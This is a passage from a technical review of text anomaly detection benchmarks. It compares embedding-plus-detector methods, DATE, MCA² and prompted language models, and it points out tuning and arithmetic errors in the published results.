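| Enron: two people's emails | 2 | 69.4 | 71.7 | 78.9 |
| IMDb: positive reviews | 1 | 46.7 | 48.6 | 56.8 |
| SST: positive sentences | 1 | 51.7 | 57.0 | 68.9 |
| Web of Science: psychology abstracts | 1 | 50.5 | 56.4 | 56.1 |
| Legitimate text messages | 1 | 49.0 | 72.9 | 74.6 |
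| DBpedia, average of five types | 1 | 87.5 | 81.0 | 90.6 |

The number of normal classes is a poor predictor of how hard a dataset is. CVDD and DATE perform at chance when only positive IMDb reviews are normal, and psychology abstracts are not much easier. Reuters has two normal classes and is one of the easiest datasets. In the other benchmark, the normal part of N24News covers at least 22 topics (its entropy is 4.44 bits), yet DATE detects food articles with an AUROC of 74.9%.

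A single label can cover several clusters of text, so pooling could still matter when the normal class has only one label. Positive reviews cover every genre of film, and psychology ranges from brain imaging to workplace surveys. But pooling doesn't explain the IMDb results, because negative reviews cover the same genres as positive ones and are therefore likely to lie among the normal texts however many boundaries a detector draws.

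The nearest-neighbour result on 20 Newsgroups is more awkward. That detector draws no overall boundary and should be unaffected by gaps between topics, yet it averages 59.4%. Deep SVDD, which fits one sphere to everything, averages 54.3%. If the single sphere were the main problem, the gap between the two should be widest on pooled data. It is 5.1 points on the 19 newsgroups but 10.8 on DBpedia, where only one type of entry is normal. (Gaps do tend to shrink when every method is near chance, so this comparison can't rule out some effect of the sphere.)

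How the outliers differ from the normal texts explains more of the table. Detectors do well on DBpedia, where the outliers are entries about a different type of thing. The outliers in IMDb differ in opinion and those in misc.forsale differ in purpose, but both overlap with the normal texts in subject matter. General-purpose embeddings seem to represent subject matter more prominently than opinion or purpose.

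### Choosing the embedding with the answers in hand

For its highest scores, *Text-ADBench* takes the best result over all 33 embeddings for each detector and dataset. Identifying the best embedding requires labelled outliers, which a label-free user doesn't have. The nearest-neighbour detector averages 90.7% over the 12 datasets with the best embedding for each, and 77.7% when its results are averaged across embeddings.

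Results for text-embedding-3-large, the largest of the three OpenAI models in the benchmark, give a more realistic idea of what a user should expect than either number. The first number assumes perfect choices, and the second includes weak embeddings that nobody would choose today. With the nearest-neighbour detector, text-embedding-3-large averages 79.9% across 20 Newsgroups, Reuters, IMDb, Enron and text messages. On the same five datasets, picking the best embedding for each gives an average of 86.4%, and averaging over all embeddings gives 71.0%.

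The ranking of detectors also depends on how the results are summarised. According to the benchmark, nearest neighbours do best overall and deep detectors have no advantage over simple ones. But if each detector is scored by its average across embeddings instead of its best result, an autoencoder, which is a deep detector, comes first with 78.9%, followed by the local outlier factor with 78.3%. These leads are small, so the safer conclusion is that several detectors perform about equally well.

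The benchmark's tables of scores have a simple structure, so one can predict missing entries from the others instead of testing every combination. With half of the entries for 20 Newsgroups hidden, the predictions were off by 3.5% on average. But the known entries are AUROCs on the same dataset, so this saves computing time only for someone who already has labelled outliers.

#### Errors in the published tables

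Some of the numbers behind these averages look wrong. In *Text-ADBench*, the deep detector DPAD scores exactly 50.00% with OpenAI embeddings on nearly every dataset for which the paper lists individual results. These scores suggest that the runs failed, and they pull down OpenAI's averages.

In the tables of Li and colleagues, the detector SO-GAAL has the same AUROC to four decimal places with BERT as with OpenAI embeddings on each of two datasets, email spam and emotions. An autoencoder on OpenAI embeddings has an AUROC of 70.7% and an AUPR of 83.6% on the emotion texts, but these can't both describe the same ranking. Outliers make up about 10% of that test set, so with this AUROC the AUPR can be at most about 74%, even if 70.7% of the outliers rank at the very top and the rest at the very bottom. These errors don't directly involve DATE or LUNAR, but they are a reason not to rely on small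 differences.

The best detector can also change when a benchmark is rerun. Li and colleagues list ECOD, which looks for extreme values in each dimension separately, as the best detector for film reviews, at 73.7% with OpenAI embeddings. Liu and colleagues got 49.0% with the same detector, embeddings and dataset, while LUNAR's score rose from 64.7% in Li and colleagues' results to 82.6% in theirs.

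### When outliers stay in the training data

Cao and colleagues, who leave the outliers in the training data, combine eight embeddings with eight detectors on six datasets.

Email spam is easy to detect, with several combinations exceeding 95%, including one that uses MiniLM, a far smaller model than the others that do well. Hate speech and offensive tweets are hard, with best scores of 64.2% and 55.9%. Cao and colleagues plot the embeddings and find that spam forms compact groups, while offensive tweets are scattered among ordinary ones. Their example is a tweet that calls the members of a movement racist. Whether it counts as offensive depends on who wrote it and in what conversation, which the text alone doesn't include.

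Nearest-neighbour detectors can miss anomalies that form compact groups. If the data contain ten slightly different copies of a prize message, each copy has nine very close neighbours, so it looks more normal than a one-off message from a friend. This may be why a nearest-neighbour detector on text-embedding-3-large scores only 17.0% on text-message spam, far below chance. In *Text-ADBench*, the same combination scores 78.0% with clean training data.

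The local outlier factor shows the same pattern on these datasets. With text-embedding-3-large, it scores 40.5% on email spam and 47.2% on text-message spam when the outliers stay in the training data. Liu and colleagues trained it on normal messages only and got 83.4% and 74.3%. Detectors that rely on a few neighbours are therefore risky on unchecked data, at least if the outliers are likely to repeat one another.

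Cao and colleagues nevertheless recommend nearest neighbours as one of the two most robust detectors, based on average ranks over the datasets. Several other detectors have a higher average AUROC with the ada-002 embedding. The best is HBOS, which builds a histogram for each dimension and averages 72.1%, against 67.8% for nearest neighbours. The paper lists 61.8% for HBOS because Cao and colleagues divided the sum of its six scores by seven. They made the same mistake for COPOD, another detector.

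### Combining several embeddings

No embedding is best everywhere, and a label-free user can't tell which one to pick. MCA², the method of Liu and colleagues, uses several at once. It trains a separate autoencoder on the vectors from each embedding model and scores a text by

$$s(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k(x)\,\big(\alpha\, r_k(x) + \beta\, c_k(x)\big)$$

where $r_k(x)$ is the reconstruction error for embedding $k$, the weights $w_k(x)$ come from a small network and sum to one, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants.

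The term $c_k(x)$ is a contrastive loss like SimCSE's, but it compares versions of a text produced by different embedding models instead of different dropout patterns. Training makes the compressed vectors of a normal text agree across models. The vectors of an unfamiliar text may disagree, which raises the score. As with SimCSE, a text's score can depend on the other texts in its batch.

All the results below come from Liu and colleagues' own runs. MCA² uses three OpenAI embeddings here.

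| Dataset | DATE | OpenAI large with LUNAR | MCA² |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 78.4 | 90.0 | 94.8 |
| BBC News | 80.3 | 97.7 | 98.6 |
| N24News | 66.1 | 85.8 | 96.6 |
| Film reviews | 48.7 | 82.6 | 83.8 |
| Hate speech | 60.1 | 71.9 | 73.8 |
| Text-message spam | 96.7 | 71.8 | 88.7 |

MCA² has the best result on nine of ten datasets, though one of those results required switching to a different set of embeddings. DATE still does best on text-message spam.

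The contrastive term accounts for most of the improvement. Without it, AUROC falls from 94.8% to 88.1% on AG News and from 83.8% to 65.9% on film reviews. The 88.1% is slightly below the 89.2% of a single autoencoder on the large OpenAI embedding, so the extra embeddings helped there only when the contrastive term trained them to agree. Replacing the learned weights with equal ones lowers AUROC by less than half a point on each of the four datasets in the ablation. Using a more varied set of models doesn't generally help either, as a mixture of OpenAI, BERT, Qwen and Llama embeddings does worse than the three OpenAI ones on nine of ten datasets.

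Tuning may account for some of MCA²'s lead. Liu and colleagues tuned the settings separately for each dataset, and the weight they chose for the contrastive loss ranges from 0.02 to 20. Their training sets contain only normal texts and they describe no separate validation outliers, so they probably chose the settings using results on the test data. Some datasets are also too small to distinguish methods with similar scores. MCA² leads LUNAR by six points on the offensive-tweet dataset, but that dataset has 21 outliers, which gives an AUROC near 60% a standard error of about seven points.

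### Asking a language model for the score

One can also show a language model some normal texts and ask it how unusual a new one is, without extracting embeddings. *Text-ADBench* tries this with Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. The prompt contains 100 random normal texts and ten new ones, and tells the model to give each new text a score between 0 and 1. For comparison, *Text-ADBench* also trains a nearest-neighbour detector and an autoencoder on 1,000 normal texts, using embeddings from the same two model families.

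| Method | Average of 12 datasets | 20 Newsgroups | IMDb | SST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted Mistral | 55.9 | 31.3 | 73.1 | 82.1 |
| Prompted Llama 3 | 54.6 | 44.1 | 50.0 | 80.9 |
| Mistral embeddings, autoencoder | 81.1 | 54.8 | 54.0 | 55.6 |
| Llama 3 embeddings, autoencoder | 79.0 | 61.9 | 50.4 | 51.5 |

Prompting does much worse on average but is far better at sentiment. A model that reads 100 favourable sentences can infer that an unfavourable one doesn't belong, even if they are all about the same kind of film. The benchmark paper gives a similar explanation, that language models can recognise sentiment directly, while embeddings may not clearly separate positive and negative texts.

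The average probably understates what even these small models can do. Prompted Llama scores exactly 50.00% on IMDb, Reuters and Web of Science, the result it would get by giving every text the same score. Prompt length is a possible cause. Li and colleagues measured an average of 290 tokens for IMDb reviews, so 100 of them come to about 29,000 tokens, and this version of Llama 3 has a context limit of about 8,000. Mistral has a limit of about 32,000 and scored 73.1% on the same reviews.

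Newer tests of prompting address other tasks. *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026) tests reasoning by having some language models generate texts with seven types of anomaly and other models find them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average accuracy, 60.0%, and no model was best on every type. Yan and colleagues use GPT-4.1-nano as a baseline for finding anomalous words. All of these models are more than a year old and several are very small. Current models can read far more normal examples at once and reason much better, so these scores are a poor guide to how well prompting would work now.

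### Test texts that the embedding model may have seen

Pretraining may give the two-step methods another advantage over DATE, which starts from random weights. 20 Newsgroups, Reuters, IMDb and the spam collections have been public for many years, and companies trained the large models on much of the public web. The training data may therefore contain the test texts, including the outliers, and perhaps their labels. Developers also compare embedding models on public test collections that include 20 Newsgroups and IMDb, so these datasets can influence which models they release.

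Exposure can weaken scores based on prediction errors, which is why Manolache and colleagues avoided pretraining. But it can improve distance-based scores, because a model that has learned to distinguish advertisements from discussions may place them further apart. Two-step methods mostly use distances, so exposure would tend to improve their benchmark results.

Exposure to the benchmark texts during pretraining can't have been decisive everywhere, though. Text-embedding-3-large averages only 51.8% over the ten detectors on 20 Newsgroups, one of the oldest and most widely copied datasets in the field. And most of what pretraining provides is knowledge of language that also applies to new data. Exposure matters more for a bank that wants to predict performance on private messages, which no embedding model was trained on. Running the same detectors on texts written after the embedding models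 finished training would give a better estimate, but none of the three benchmarks includes such a test.
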